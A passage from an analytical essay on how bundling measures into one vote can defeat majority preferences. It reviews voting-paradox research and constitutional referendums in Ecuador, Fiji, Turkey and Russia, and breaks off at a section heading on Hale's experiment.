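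The same reasoning applies to a harmful part of a bill. The voter in the pension example gains 10 from a new pension, so she would accept the end of court review even if she lost almost 10 from it instead of 6. If she also has an existing pension worth 20 that will lapse unless the bill passes, she would accept a loss of almost 30. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law fixes the fallback, but a government that can let a programme run out can make the fallback worse and then attach a more harmful part to the bill that renews the programme.

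Romer and Rosenthal also suggested a way to test their theory. Oregon's school districts could raise a certain amount without a vote, based on what each had spent in 1916. The theory predicts that districts with a low 1916 base would have higher budgets decades later, other things being equal, because their voters faced a worse fallback. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing this test when they published the paper.

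### Majorities on each issue and on the whole package

Even without a self-interested agenda-setter, voting on measures separately and voting on them as a package can produce opposite results. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three proposals. Two voters like all three proposals, and the other three voters each like only one, a different one for each voter. Every proposal then has three supporters and passes in a separate vote. But three of the five voters dislike two of the three results, so a package of all three proposals would fail by three votes to two.

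This is Anscombe's paradox, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. In the closely related Ostrogorski paradox, a party wins although its opponent agrees with the majority on most or even all issues. With the same five voters, a party that opposed all three proposals would beat a party that supported them, although a majority supports each proposal.

In *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, Drutman finds a similar effect among American voters. Democrats had majority support on each of four issues but led in only 54% of the possible bundles of those issues.

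These paradoxes don't prove that separate votes are better. In the example, the package vote blocks three proposals that majorities want, but separate votes leave most voters on the losing side of most proposals. Each method follows a majority, but the majorities are made up of different people.

Anscombe's paradox can occur only when voters are fairly divided. It cannot occur if the winning sides on the separate issues average at least three-quarters of the vote. Baharav and colleagues extend this rule to voters who care more about some issues than others. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), the paradox also cannot occur if no two voters disagree on more than about 41% of the issues.

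The three-quarters rule does not protect against a harmful bundle, because it applies only to a choice between everything the majority wants and the exact opposite. If every voter had the preferences in the pension example, they would all agree about both parts and still pass the bundle.

### A bundle with two unpopular parts

*It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) studies how well bundles serve voters and how far a hostile agenda-setter could exploit them. In its model, voters like or dislike each measure and care about all measures equally, so they vote for a bundle if they like more than half of its measures. The table gives the paper's first example, with +1 for a measure the voter likes and −1 for one she dislikes.

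| | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 | Vote on the bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Voter 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | Yes |
| Voter 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | Yes |
| Voter 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Voter 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Result | Would pass 4–1 | Would fail 2–3 | Would fail 2–3 | Passes 3–2 |

Voters 2 and 3 decide the outcome. Each accepts one measure she dislikes to get two she likes, so measures 2 and 3 pass even though a majority opposes each of them.

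Jones and colleagues use two scores to judge such results, both running from −1 to 1. The utility score measures voters' overall satisfaction. If a bundle passes, the score is the number of likes minus dislikes, divided by the number of voters times the number of measures. If the bundle fails, the sign is reversed, so that blocking an unpopular bundle counts as a gain. Here, with 8 likes and 7 dislikes, the score is (8 − 7)/15 = 1/15.

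The issue score is the number of measures on which the bundle gives the same result as separate votes, minus the number on which the results differ, divided by the total number of measures. Here the results match on one measure and differ on two, so the score is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3.

The group was right to pass the bundle by the utility score but wrong by the issue score. Separate votes would do better on both scores, passing measure 1 and rejecting the other two, for a utility score of 5/15 and an issue score of 1.

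### Random bundles and hostile ones

If each voter's opinion of each measure is like a coin toss, a bundle does slightly more good than harm on average. When the number of voters n and the number of measures m are both large, the expected utility score is about 2/(π√(nm)).

The formula multiplies two small imbalances. By chance, one side of the vote is usually larger, with an average margin of about √(2n/π) voters, and the remaining voters cancel out. Each extra voter is on the winning side because she agrees with the result on more measures than she disagrees with, by about √(2m/π) on average. The product, (2/π)√(nm), is the total gain, and dividing it by nm gives the score.

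With 101 voters and 101 measures, the expected score is about 0.006, compared with about 0.08 for separate votes under the same assumptions. So a random bundle is better than a coin toss, but its main advantage over separate votes is that it saves time. Randomly splitting a bundle into k smaller ones multiplies the expected score by about √k, so four bundles score about twice as high as one. The expected score also rises when voters agree more, reaching about 0.2 if every voter has a 60% chance of liking each measure.

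The results are much worse if the person designing the bundles wants to defeat the majority on every measure. Jones and colleagues borrow methods from gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. In one example, seven voters consider nine measures. Each voter likes four and dislikes five, so all seven reject the bundle. But seven of the measures have four supporters each, so they would pass separately.

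Bundling can also pass unpopular measures. If the likes and dislikes in the example were swapped, all seven voters would approve the bundle, even though majorities opposed seven of its nine parts. A landslide for a package is therefore poor evidence that most voters support any particular part of it.

Splitting a bundle into a few smaller ones may not help. Jones and colleagues construct a case with 13 voters and 21 measures, 11 of them popular and 10 unpopular. If the popular measures go in one bundle and the unpopular ones in another, the popular bundle gets only two votes and the unpopular one gets ten. The result on every measure is then the opposite of what most voters want.

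An agenda-setter can also gain by splitting a bundle that would fail. Suppose three vegetarians, three people who eat only meat and one person who eats everything are ordering a pizza. They reject a pizza with both meat and vegetables by six votes to one. But if someone proposes the meat toppings first and the vegetables afterwards, each proposal passes by four votes to three. A leader whose package of new powers is too unpopular to pass might succeed in the same way by proposing several smaller packages.

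### A test with American opinions

Jones and colleagues then applied their model to real opinions, using a survey conducted after the 2020 election by the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic project. They kept 11 of 15 policy questions, including immigration, taxes on millionaires, greenhouse gas regulation, assault weapons and health spending. They created 1,000 imaginary committees, each with 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others, and had a computer search for the bundles that would do most to defeat the majority.

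In every committee, the computer found a way to bundle the 11 issues so that more than half of them went against the majority. In most committees the maximum was 7 or 8 issues. In the most extreme case, three bundles led the committee to reject ten proposals that most of its members supported, with free trade agreements the only exception.

These committees were probably easier to manipulate than a random sample of Americans. To keep the search manageable, Jones and colleagues dropped the four questions on which people agreed most, such as the one on background checks for gun buyers. They also excluded anyone who was neutral on any of the remaining 11, which left only 844 of about 8,300 respondents. People with an opinion on all 11 may be unusual in other ways. None of the 11 issues concerned courts, elections or other checks on power, so the test doesn't show how readily people would trade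 these for policies they want.

Two of the researchers, Jones and Christakis (2025), later used these results in a newspaper essay, *Why Trump’s ‘One Big Beautiful Bill’ Is Bad for Democracy*. They criticised President-elect Donald Trump's plan to combine immigration, energy and tax laws in one bill, arguing that it could turn unpopular policies into law even if most voters and legislators opposed them. Their simulations support the claim that this is possible, but how likely it was depends on what members of Congress thought of each part. Trump's party also had a very small majority, and Buchanan and Tullock's argument suggests that a package in that situation may have a more innocent purpose, which is to let members with different priorities make a deal.

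### How realistic the assumptions are

Jones and colleagues assume that a voter's opinion of one measure doesn't depend on whether another passes. Cooter and Gilbert proposed a similar test for deciding whether two measures are separate subjects. Jones and colleagues cite research suggesting that the assumption holds more often than not, even for related issues. But it may fail for a benefit and the check that protects it. If the courts can force a government to keep paying a pension, a voter may care more about court review once the pension exists. Her answer in a separate vote on the courts would then depend on what she expected to happen to the pension.

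The assumption that voters care equally about every measure is less realistic. It rules out the simplest harmful bundle, one benefit paired with one loss, because voters would be indifferent to it. In this model, a bundle needs at least two benefits to win support for one loss. Real voters can care so much about one benefit that they accept several losses to get it. Drutman's data suggest how uneven these priorities can be. Among voters who sided with Democrats on three of the four issues, Joe Biden led Trump by 54.2% to 21%. Among those who sided with Republicans on three, Trump led by 70.2% to 4.4%. Party loyalty and the candidates themselves may explain part of this difference, but the importance of the fourth issue may too.

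Packages can be further from majority views when voters have different priorities. Baharav and colleagues prove that if all voters weight the issues in the same way, there is always a package that agrees with the majority on more than half of the total weight and has at least as many supporters as opponents. This guarantee disappears when voters' weights differ. Even with only two different sets of weights among voters, every package that avoids defeat can be very far from what majorities want on the separate issues. But differing priorities also make vote trading useful. A package that defeats a majority on one issue may still be good for voters overall if that majority hardly cared about the issue.

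Jones and colleagues also assume sincere voting, meaning that people vote for a bundle whenever they prefer it to the status quo. A voter who expects another offer might instead reject an acceptable bundle in the hope of a better one. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes earlier theories in which this strategic voting greatly reduces an agenda-setter's power. It argues that those theories consider too few kinds of agenda, and that the agenda-setter has more influence over strategic voters than they suggest under the procedures legislatures really use. Strategic voting is harder in a referendum because millions of people would have to coordinate. The second offer may also be no better, as Chávez's two referendums on re-election showed.

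The agenda-setter also needs detailed knowledge of voters' opinions, because the method depends on which measures the same people like, not only on how popular each measure is. In the test with American opinions, the computer knew what each of the 31 committee members thought about all 11 issues. Jones and colleagues point out that committee chairs often know their members well and that companies study their customers closely, and AI systems might make such information cheaper to collect. Designing the bundles also takes a lot of computation, since there are 678,570 ways to divide 11 issues into groups and about 1.4 billion ways to divide 15.

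This limits elaborate manipulation much more than it limits a simple harmful bundle. A government that wants to weaken the courts only needs to find one benefit that most voters value more than the courts, which doesn't require searching through thousands of combinations. An ordinary opinion poll might be enough.

### Voters who want fewer checks

The voter in the pension example would keep the courts if she could. Other voters, as explained earlier, may want to remove checks that make politicians cheaper for the rich to bribe. That argument comes from a model by Acemoglu and colleagues of when removing checks is rational. In the model, a poor majority first decides whether the constitution should include checks on the president, and then elects a president. Next, everyone learns whether the rich have organised well enough to offer bribes. Finally, the president sets taxes and decides who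 gets the money.

Without checks, the president keeps some of the revenue and gives the rest to the poor. The rich can't gain by bribing him because he already has the policy he likes best. With checks, he can't take anything for himself, so the rich, if organised, can profit by paying him to cut transfers to the poor.

When politicians care mainly about their own income, a bribed president gives the poor nothing. Voters then remove the checks if the chance that the rich are organised is greater than the share of revenue an unchecked president would keep. Suppose he would keep 20% and there is a 30% chance that the rich are organised. The poor can expect 80% of the revenue without checks but only 70% with them, so they vote to remove the checks. If the chance were 10%, they could expect 90% with checks and would keep them.

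Better courts change this calculation. If honest judges could prevent bribery half the time, the 30% chance would fall to 15%, and the poor would again prefer to keep the checks. So people whose courts already work badly may have the most reason to give up other limits on the president, even though they might need those limits later.

The model has only one period, so it leaves out the risk that the president will later stop paying the poor or become impossible to remove. This is its main weakness as a guide to lasting concentrations of power, because voters who considered that risk would value the checks more.

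Acemoglu and colleagues support the theory with evidence from Latin America. Voters approved constitutions that gave the president more power in Venezuela in 1999, with 72% of the vote, and in Bolivia in 2009, with 61%. In both countries, earlier presidents had promised change and failed to deliver it, and the new leaders said that a small elite controlled politics. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence doesn't establish exactly why people voted as they did, and that the leaders' speeches never explicitly argued that checks make presidents cheaper to bribe.

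They also point out that the share of Bolivians satisfied with their democracy rose from 24% in 2005 to 50% in 2009. But it had already reached 41% by 2007, before the new constitution, so most of the increase must have had other causes, perhaps including Evo Morales's election and policies.

The model is also hard to apply to these referendums because its voters decide only whether to have checks, while Venezuelans and Bolivians voted on whole constitutions. The same result could support either Acemoglu and colleagues' theory or the theory that voters approved an unpopular change only because it was bundled with other provisions.

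Approval of a package is therefore weak evidence that its designers deceived voters. The voters in Acemoglu and colleagues' model know what they are giving up and do so willingly. Those in Jones and colleagues' model know the contents of every bundle, and a hostile agenda-setter can still defeat them. A critic who says that a government deceived voters needs further evidence, such as proof that it hid a clause or misstated what the clause would do.

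To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how people would vote on the harmful part alone, before and after having it explained to them. The voters Acemoglu and colleagues describe would accept it both times. The voter in the pension example would reject it both times, because she understood it from the start and only lacked a chance to vote on it separately. Voters who had been misled might accept it at first and reject it after the explanation. Referendum results don't show any of this, but survey experiments can show some of it.

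## Constitutional packages in Ecuador, Turkey and Fiji, 2008 to 2013

The bargaining before a constitutional change and the events after it can also help show why people supported it. Between 2008 and 2013, Ecuador, Turkey and Fiji each adopted a constitutional package that combined new rights with changes that strengthened the people in power. Legal scholars have since studied where the rights came from and whether they had much effect.

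### Buying support with rights

In Dixon's theory of rights as bribes, a leader wants to stay in power but faces a legal obstacle, such as a term limit or a court that could expose wrongdoing. Seizing power illegally has become riskier, so the leader tries to change the constitution. That usually takes wide support, and sometimes a referendum. Social movements can provide this support because their many followers can campaign and vote, and because their participation makes the process look inclusive.

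The leader then needs something to offer them. Dixon argues that constitutional rights are often the easiest thing to agree on, though a movement might instead ask for seats in the legislature or particular policies. Many movements have made new rights their main goal, foreign governments and organisations encourage them, and a leader can promise a right without giving up much at the time.

A leader who stays in office longer appoints more of the judges and officials who are supposed to enforce the new rights and who might have blocked the leader's next constitutional change. The changes to the structure of government may still look modest, because provisions such as a second presidential term are normal in many democracies.

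Dixon gives several reasons why movements might accept such a deal. A single-cause group may judge an offer only by what it does for that cause, and its leaders may prefer a new constitutional right to slower practical gains because they can show the right to members. Other movements are too optimistic, and praise from abroad can add to their optimism. But some recognize the danger. In 2008, indigenous leaders in Ecuador supported President Rafael Correa's constitution even though they worried that his victories would come at their expense.

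She argues only that this kind of bargaining played some part in Ecuador and Fiji. She accepts that a party may sincerely want both a stronger state and more rights, or may adopt rights mainly to impress foreigners.

### Ecuador and the rights of nature

Ecuador's 2008 constitution was the first in the world to give legal rights to nature. It recognised nature's right to exist and regenerate, and let anyone demand that the authorities respect this right. Indigenous peoples gained the right to be consulted before companies extracted resources from their land, and two of their languages, Kichwa and Shuar, became official for "intercultural relations".

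The constitution also strengthened the president. It allowed two consecutive terms, which the 1998 constitution had not. Correa's supporters argued that the term he had begun under the old constitution didn't count, so he could stay in office for more than ten years. The president could also dissolve the National Assembly if it repeatedly obstructed the national development plan without good reason, and the state gained broad control over "strategic sectors" such as oil and water.

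Ecuador's 2008 constitution banned mining and drilling in protected areas, but the same provision let the National Assembly make exceptions at the president's request. A separate vote on environmental rights would not have let voters keep the ban and reject the exception, because both fell under that subject.

Dixon thinks Correa offered the rights strategically. He had called environmental protesters "infantile", and he resisted several indigenous demands while the constitution was being drafted. Indigenous groups wanted a veto over extraction on their land and got only consultation. They wanted Kichwa to be a full official language, and Correa replied that learning English was more important. Even so, the indigenous party Pachakutik held rallies for the constitution around the country.

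*Constructing the Rights of Nature* (2018) gives more credit to the movements, attributing the success to strong indigenous organisations and to environmental groups that had spent decades building national support. This is compatible with Dixon's account, since a leader has little reason to bargain with a weak movement, but "bribe" fits less well because the groups' gains came from their own long campaign. The assembly that wrote the constitution also gave an amnesty to 357 environmental activists facing charges over protests against mining and oil.

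It is also unclear how much Correa needed their votes. Dixon considers their support decisive, but she also reports that his approval was between 75% and 80% in 2007. With that much popularity, he might have won the referendum without them.

The rights did little to restrain his government. In 2009 the interim legislature passed a mining law. Indigenous groups challenged it, but the Constitutional Court upheld it under the exception for projects in the national interest. When campaigners used the rights of nature to challenge a large open-pit mine in the Amazon, a judge ruled that their interest was private while the mine served the public. He also found that the mine didn't affect protected areas, although an inspector from the environment ministry had given evidence that it did.

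Another test was a plan to leave the oil under Yasuní National Park in the ground in exchange for about $3.5 billion in foreign contributions over ten years, roughly half the oil's value. Correa withdrew from the plan, accepted a revised version, and abandoned that version in 2013, when contributions had reached only $330 million.

Meanwhile Correa's power grew. Further amendments in 2011 increased the government's control over the media and the courts. A court sentenced Mónica Chuji, an indigenous leader who had helped write the constitution, to a year in prison for defamation after she accused a member of the government of corruption. In 2015 the Constitutional Court, whose judges had almost all been appointed under Correa, let the legislature abolish presidential term limits without a referendum. After large protests Correa agreed not to run in 2017, and voters later restored the limits.

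In 2021, after Correa had left office, the Constitutional Court relied on the rights of nature to stop mining in Los Cedros, a protected forest. The constitutional text had not changed since 2009, which supports Dixon's view that such rights depend on who controls the courts. But it also means that the movements had gained a right that outlasted Correa's presidency.

### Fiji's constitution without a vote

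Fiji's military commander, Frank Bainimarama, took power in a coup in 2006. In 2009 the Court of Appeal ruled his government unlawful, and he responded by abolishing the 1997 constitution. The Commonwealth and the Pacific Islands Forum suspended Fiji, and the European Union withheld aid for its sugar industry. Dixon argues that by then Fiji was bound to get a new constitution and elections, and the dispute was about when and on whose terms.

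Bainimarama's main offer was equal voting rights. Earlier constitutions had divided seats in parliament between ethnic groups, and the 1990 constitution gave indigenous Fijians 37 seats and the country's large Indian minority 27. The 2013 constitution abolished ethnic seats and lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. It also promised rights to health care, housing, food and water.

In return, the prime minister gained broad power over the public service, and the armed forces became responsible for the "well-being" of Fijians as well as their defence. The attorney general gained a role in choosing judges, and the government could restrict speech for many reasons, including to protect respect for public institutions. Bainimarama had governed for years without an election while his government consulted people about reform.

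In 2012 Bainimarama appointed an independent commission under the legal scholar Yash Ghai to write the constitution. Its draft threatened his chances of staying in power, and he rejected it, saying it broke the principles of equality he had promised. The objection was partly an excuse, but the draft would have created a largely unelected national assembly. The government then wrote its own version and adopted it after a short consultation, without a constituent assembly or a referendum.

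Fijians therefore never had a chance to refuse the package, which makes Fiji weak evidence about how people vote on bundles. Any political benefit from the new rights would have been acceptance of the government and votes at the next election. Bainimarama's party won 59.2% of the vote in 2014. But his support was already about 66% in a 2011 poll, two years before the constitution, so his popularity can't have depended on it. His promises of equality, which went back to at least 2008, may have helped make him popular.

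The government delivered some of the benefits without any court ordering it to, expanding water treatment, bringing electricity to rural areas and improving access to housing. But it restricted political rights. In 2010 it suspended the existing parties from the coming election, so they had to compete under new names and with less familiar candidates. After the election, parliament expelled three opposition members for their language, and police detained others who had attended a discussion of the constitution.

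This pattern makes sense for a government that wants to be popular and hard to remove, because clean water wins votes and a free opposition can take them away. Bainimarama still left office after the 2022 election, so Fiji's constitution did not make him impossible to defeat. The pattern suggests that people offered a package should ask which of its benefits the government would have reason to deliver anyway.

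### Turkey's twenty-six amendments

Turkey in 2010 is a better test of bundling because voters had a real choice and the government could easily have split up the package. The constitution dated from 1982, when the army ruled the country, and Turks had amended it many times to make it more liberal. Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) had clashed with the Constitutional Court, which had blocked its attempt to lift a ban on headscarves in education.

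Parliament approved the AKP's twenty-six proposed amendments by more than three-fifths but less than two-thirds, so Article 175 of the constitution required a referendum. The same article let parliament decide which amendments voters would judge together and which separately. Houston recounts that opposition parties and civil society groups repeatedly asked for separate votes, but the government insisted on a single question. It had never before put so many changes into one package without proposing a new constitution.

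Many of the changes were popular. They permitted affirmative action for women, gave state employees collective bargaining rights, created an ombudsman to hear complaints against the authorities, and removed the immunity of those responsible for the 1980 military coup. The referendum took place on 12 September, the coup's thirtieth anniversary, and the AKP presented the whole package as a way to end the army's influence over politics.

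The controversial amendments added seats to Turkey's Constitutional Court and to the Supreme Council of Judges and Public Prosecutors, which appoints, transfers and disciplines judges and prosecutors. They also changed how members were chosen, which gave the governing party more influence over both bodies. The justice minister continued to preside over the council, and critics considered this a threat to its independence.

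Turnout was 74%, and 58% voted yes. President Barack Obama phoned Erdoğan to congratulate him, and the Venice Commission's first report was favourable. Houston writes in her abstract that "no one noticed" the illiberal nature of the judicial changes, but her own account contradicts this. Secular parties campaigned against the changes, one analyst called the vote a referendum on the judiciary with mostly cosmetic additions, and Kurdish groups boycotted the vote. The judicial changes did not stay hidden, though some voters may have missed them.

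Many supporters knew about these judicial changes and saw them as one of the package's benefits. The secular establishment had dominated the old judiciary, and some Turks and foreign observers thought that new ways of choosing judges would make it more representative. Others wanted a strong leader whom judges could not obstruct.

### From 2010 to the presidential system

In 2017 Turkey replaced its parliamentary system with a presidency that could issue decrees and appoint ministers and many judges without parliament's approval. The Venice Commission, which had welcomed the 2010 changes, warned that the new system lacked the checks needed to prevent authoritarian rule. Houston calls the 2010 referendum the turning point. In her account, the AKP used its new influence over appointments to weaken judicial review, which removed an obstacle to the later concentration of power.

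This is a plausible account of what the judicial changes did. It is harder to show that bundling caused the outcome, because that also requires that voters would have rejected the judicial changes in a separate vote and that a more independent judiciary would have prevented or greatly weakened the presidential system.

Separate votes could well have changed the result of Turkey's 2010 referendum. If everyone who voted no had also opposed the judicial changes, opposition from about one in seven yes voters would have been enough to defeat those changes. Many people may have voted yes mainly to get affirmative action or to see the coup's leaders prosecuted. But nobody knows how many, and voters might have approved every question on a longer ballot out of loyalty to the AKP.

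The second condition is more doubtful. Voters approved the presidential system in a separate referendum in 2017. In July 2016, part of the army had attempted a coup, and the authorities dismissed thousands of judges and prosecutors during the state of emergency that followed. Erdoğan also kept winning elections. Independent judges might have resisted some of the dismissals and protected his opponents, but he had other ways to gain power. The bundle probably made the judicial changes easier to pass, but there is much less reason to think that Turkey would have kept its parliamentary system without the bundle.

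Houston argues that Turkey could have avoided this decline with a single-subject rule. The Constitutional Court could probably have enforced the rule in 2010, because it was still independent and had already been willing to block the AKP. Opponents could also have concentrated their campaign on the judges, and a yes vote would at least have shown that most voters accepted the change.

But the government could have argued that all twenty-six amendments had the single subject of undoing the legacy of military rule, which is how it presented them. Even a strict court would probably have kept the judicial changes together. Some of these altered access to the Constitutional Court, so a question limited to the judiciary might still have combined an attractive reform with new powers over appointments. A party that lost the vote could also have tried again, as Chávez did in Venezuela. A single-subject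 rule would have given voters a better chance to stop the judicial changes, which is a much weaker claim than Houston's that it would have saved Turkish democracy.

### Reform or abuse?

Dixon and the law professor David Landau later extended her argument in a book about leaders who use the ideas of liberal democracy to weaken it. They call this "abusive constitutional borrowing", and their main definition requires the leader to act in bad faith. Tushnet (2021), in *Review of Dixon and Landau's Abusive Constitutional Borrowing*, agrees that intention should be the test, because almost any constitutional change can help democracy in one country and damage it in another. But he doubts that anyone can identify bad faith without first deciding whether they like the government's policies.

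Tushnet imagines a party that wins an election by promising major reforms but has only a few years to deliver them, while its defeated rivals may still control the courts. Such a party could have honest reasons to seek a longer term for its leader or to change how the country chooses judges. Judges should be independent, but democracies also want them to be accountable, so politicians help appoint constitutional judges almost everywhere. The AKP's supporters made a similar argument in 2010.

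Tushnet is especially sceptical of the claim that Ecuador's environmental rights were a sham. The same constitution promised education and health care, which oil and mining could fund. A government that sincerely wanted to keep both the environmental and the social promises might still sacrifice a forest to fund schools. In his view, Correa's critics mostly disagreed with how Correa made this trade-off, and their disagreement doesn't prove that he never meant to keep his promises.

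Tushnet also points out that governments constantly adopt popular policies to win votes. Brazil's *bolsa família*, which made payments to poor families, helped the Workers' Party at elections, but that does not make it abusive. Likewise, a pension or a right for women in a bundle is no less valuable because a government hopes to gain from it, so critics need to show what is wrong with the rest of the bundle.

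In *Abusive Constitutional Borrowing*, a reply that shares its title with their book, Dixon and Landau describe evidence of bad faith that doesn't depend on whether one likes a government's programme. A leader may have shown no interest in a right before offering it, or may drop it soon afterwards even though circumstances haven't changed. The government may also avoid normal debate, as when Nicaragua's supreme court excluded opposition-appointed judges from a case on presidential term limits.

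Dixon and Landau also recommend comparing a change with what other democracies do. Many allow presidents two terms, but hardly any that work well allow unlimited re-election. This comparison can mislead when a government combines several changes, each of which exists in some healthy democracy. Such changes can be much more dangerous together, a point Dixon and Landau credit to the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele. For example, a new way to appoint judges may be harmless by itself, but not if the same government is also redrawing electoral districts and taking over the media. Separate votes could make this danger harder to notice, because voters would consider each change in isolation.

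On Ecuador, Dixon and Landau reply that Correa had never supported environmental rights before 2008 and made no effort to implement them afterwards, even though rising oil and gas prices had improved the state's finances. Dixon's earlier account is less one-sided, since it says that Correa agreed to the revised Yasuní plan. Higher oil prices also made it more expensive to leave oil in the ground.

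Dixon and Landau's best evidence is a 2010 memo in which Correa reportedly warned judges that they would be personally liable for losses if they blocked public projects such as mines. Tushnet objects that the memo was only "allegedly circulated", and they answer that better proof would have put individual judges at risk. If the memo is genuine, it is hard to explain as a trade-off between protecting forests and funding schools, because a government can decide that a mine is worth the damage without threatening the judges who review the decision.

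Dixon and Landau admit that some cases are borderline and that people may recognise an abuse only after it has happened. A test of intention is therefore of limited use to someone who has to vote next week. They also describe a weaker kind of abuse that requires only a serious harmful effect on democracy. Voters may do better to examine that effect, because an honest reformer's new powers will pass to the next leader, who may be less honest.

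### Why new constitutions are hard to split

A new constitution is always a package, because its parts depend on one another and its drafters, who must settle dozens of issues in limited time, could rarely agree without trading concessions. A single vote on the final text is therefore not a sign of manipulation, so Ecuador cannot fairly be criticised for holding one. The AKP had less justification for a single vote in Turkey, because collective bargaining for state employees had nothing to do with how the country chose its judges.

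Dixon proposes making constitutions harder to replace than to amend. Amendments don't usually have a deadline and can deal with one issue at a time, which makes any trade easier to see. Making replacement harder would also stop leaders from avoiding a rule on separate votes by proposing a whole new constitution. But it would also make it harder for countries to replace a bad constitution, such as one written by generals.

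She also recommends requiring more support for changes to the basic rules of democracy than for other amendments, as South Africa does. If new rights needed 60% of the legislature and a change to term limits needed 75%, a package containing both would need 75%. A movement that wanted only the rights would then do better to propose them alone than to join a leader who wanted its support for changing term limits.

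Such a rule still needs someone to enforce it. Ecuador's 2008 constitution had three procedures for changing it, from easy to difficult, and the Constitutional Court let Correa's allies use the easiest to abolish term limits. Dixon also accepts that a dominant party is unlikely to adopt such rules. She thinks drafters are most likely to agree to them when nobody knows who will win the next election.

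## Whether popular provisions change votes: Russia in 2020 and survey experiments

In the summer of 2020 Russians voted yes or no on about 200 constitutional changes as a single package. The changes required the state to index pensions every year and keep the minimum wage at or above subsistence level, and they defined marriage as the union of a man and a woman. They also reset the count of President Vladimir Putin's terms, which let him run again in 2024 and potentially stay in office until 2036. Pollsters asked people about some of the parts as well as the whole, and a political scientist later ran an experiment on the package. Russia therefore offers evidence about how people felt about the harmful part by itself, which the result of Turkey's 2010 referendum can't provide.

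### How the reset entered the package

Putin announced the vote on 15 January without mentioning his own terms, and asked the public to suggest amendments. The bill he sent to parliament on 2 March contained the marriage clause and social commitments but not the reset, according to Hale's *The Value of Values for Autocrats* (2025). On 10 March Valentina Tereshkova, a member of parliament and the first woman in space, proposed the reset from the floor. The Warsaw research institute OSW, in *“Everlasting Putin” and the reform of the Russian Constitution* (2020), called it the most important amendment in the bill.

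The government had reason to avoid a separate vote on resetting Putin's term count. *Building voting coalitions in electoral authoritarian regimes* (Chaisty and Whitefield, 2023) points out that polls had found strong support for presidential term limits throughout the post-Soviet period, and that Putin's decision in 2011 to seek a third term set off mass protests. In 2020 the official campaign hardly mentioned the reset, and the information page for electronic voting at first left it out. When journalists asked why the advertising also omitted it, Putin's spokesman replied that there were far too many amendments to mention in an advertisement.

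### Polls on the parts and on the whole

The Levada Center (2020), an independent pollster that the Russian state lists as a "foreign agent", asked about the package several times with different questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Levada Center survey | For | Against | Undecided, not voting or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, before the reset | 25% | 10% | 65% |
| March | 40% | 34% | 26% |
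| April | 47% | 31% | 22% |
| Late June, people still intending to vote | 54% | 29% | 17% |

The Levada Center ran the February survey with "information support" from the publication Open Media. At that point, 64% of people had no clear idea of the main changes. By March, opposition in Levada's polling had more than tripled, partly because Levada used a new question that pushed undecided people to choose.

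Denis Volkov, Levada's deputy director, thought that the reset was also responsible. According to Goble's summary of his analysis (2020, *Pandemic has Helped Putin Recover Support for Constitutional Amendments, Volkov Says*), Russians first supported the amendments because they hoped for a better life. Many, including Putin supporters, then turned against the package because of the reset, until the pandemic drew their attention back to the social clauses. The reset stayed in the package while support recovered, so if Volkov is right, votes depended partly on which clause people had in mind.

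The social clauses were very popular. Statista, a company that republishes other organisations' data, puts support in January at 91% for indexing pensions and 90% for the minimum wage. Popular clauses are also easy to write. The opposition party Yabloko published a Levada poll in which 74% of Russians supported its rival package, which included state-funded treatment for childhood diseases. Yabloko had an interest in that result. Unlike the government, though, it couldn't put its package on the ballot.

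The reset was much less popular than the social clauses, but it was not clearly unpopular. When the Levada Center asked about it directly in late June, 52% of people approved and 44% did not. Of the 682 people who had voted for the amendments or intended to, 89% approved of the reset and 10% disapproved. Of the 295 who had voted against them or spoiled their ballots, or intended to, 10% approved. Across both groups, about 65% approved of the reset and about 70% backed the whole package. On these figures, the reset would have won by itself, and the other clauses added only about five points.

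That estimate may be too low. People who had decided to vote yes may have persuaded themselves to approve of the reset, and they answered after months of one-sided campaigning about the other provisions. In March, the Levada Center found that 46% of respondents wanted Putin as president after 2024 and 40% did not, a much narrower margin.

Chaisty and Whitefield attribute more of the result to the popular clauses. They surveyed 1,200 Russians by telephone in the weeks after the vote and found that only 17% of the electorate had backed the changes chiefly because they let Putin stay. Even among his most loyal supporters, about a quarter of the electorate, only 47% gave that as the main reason for their yes vote. Among yes voters outside this core, social benefits accounted for 43% of the main reasons given. They conclude that the government won because the additional amendments attracted people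 beyond Putin's base.

But a person's main reason for voting yes doesn't show how she would have voted on the reset alone. Someone who voted yes mainly for a better pension may also have been content for Putin to stay. Levada's question comes closer to identifying the people who accepted the reset only because it came with something else. They made up about one in ten yes voters.

Others noticed the benefits but still opposed the package. *Young Russians Want Putin to Step Back From Power* (Sasse and Krawatzek, 2020), published shortly before the vote, reported on a mid-April survey of 3,000 Russians aged 16 to 34, mostly in large cities. More than half named the social guarantees as the most important amendment, and only 13% named the changes to the political order. But 29% planned to vote no and only 15% planned to vote yes. Two-thirds wanted Putin to step aside in 2024.

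### Doubts about the official result

The official result was 78% in favour on a turnout of about 67%. Voting lasted a week, which raised fears of manipulation, and days before it ended the state pollster VTsIOM published an exit poll showing 76% support, as The Moscow Times reported in *Exit Poll Shows Russians Strongly Backing Constitution Reforms* (2020). Chaisty and Whitefield rely on estimates by the analyst Sergei Shpilkin, whose method looks for suspicious voting patterns in districts with especially high turnout. Adjusted for these patterns, the yes vote was an estimated 65% and turnout 42%. That would mean about 27% of the electorate voted yes, compared with the official 53%.

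The package probably still won a majority of the genuine votes. In a national survey VTsIOM conducted for Hale's research project in spring 2021, 66% of those who said they had voted recalled voting yes, although people's memories of a past vote tend to shift towards their current views.

Some of the package's success had little to do with its contents. The Communist Party called for a no vote while liberal leaders favoured abstention, and over 70% of Communist supporters stayed at home. Of all non-voters, 56% said they stayed at home mainly because their vote wouldn't matter. When opponents don't vote, a government needs to win over fewer people with benefits.

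### Hale's experiment

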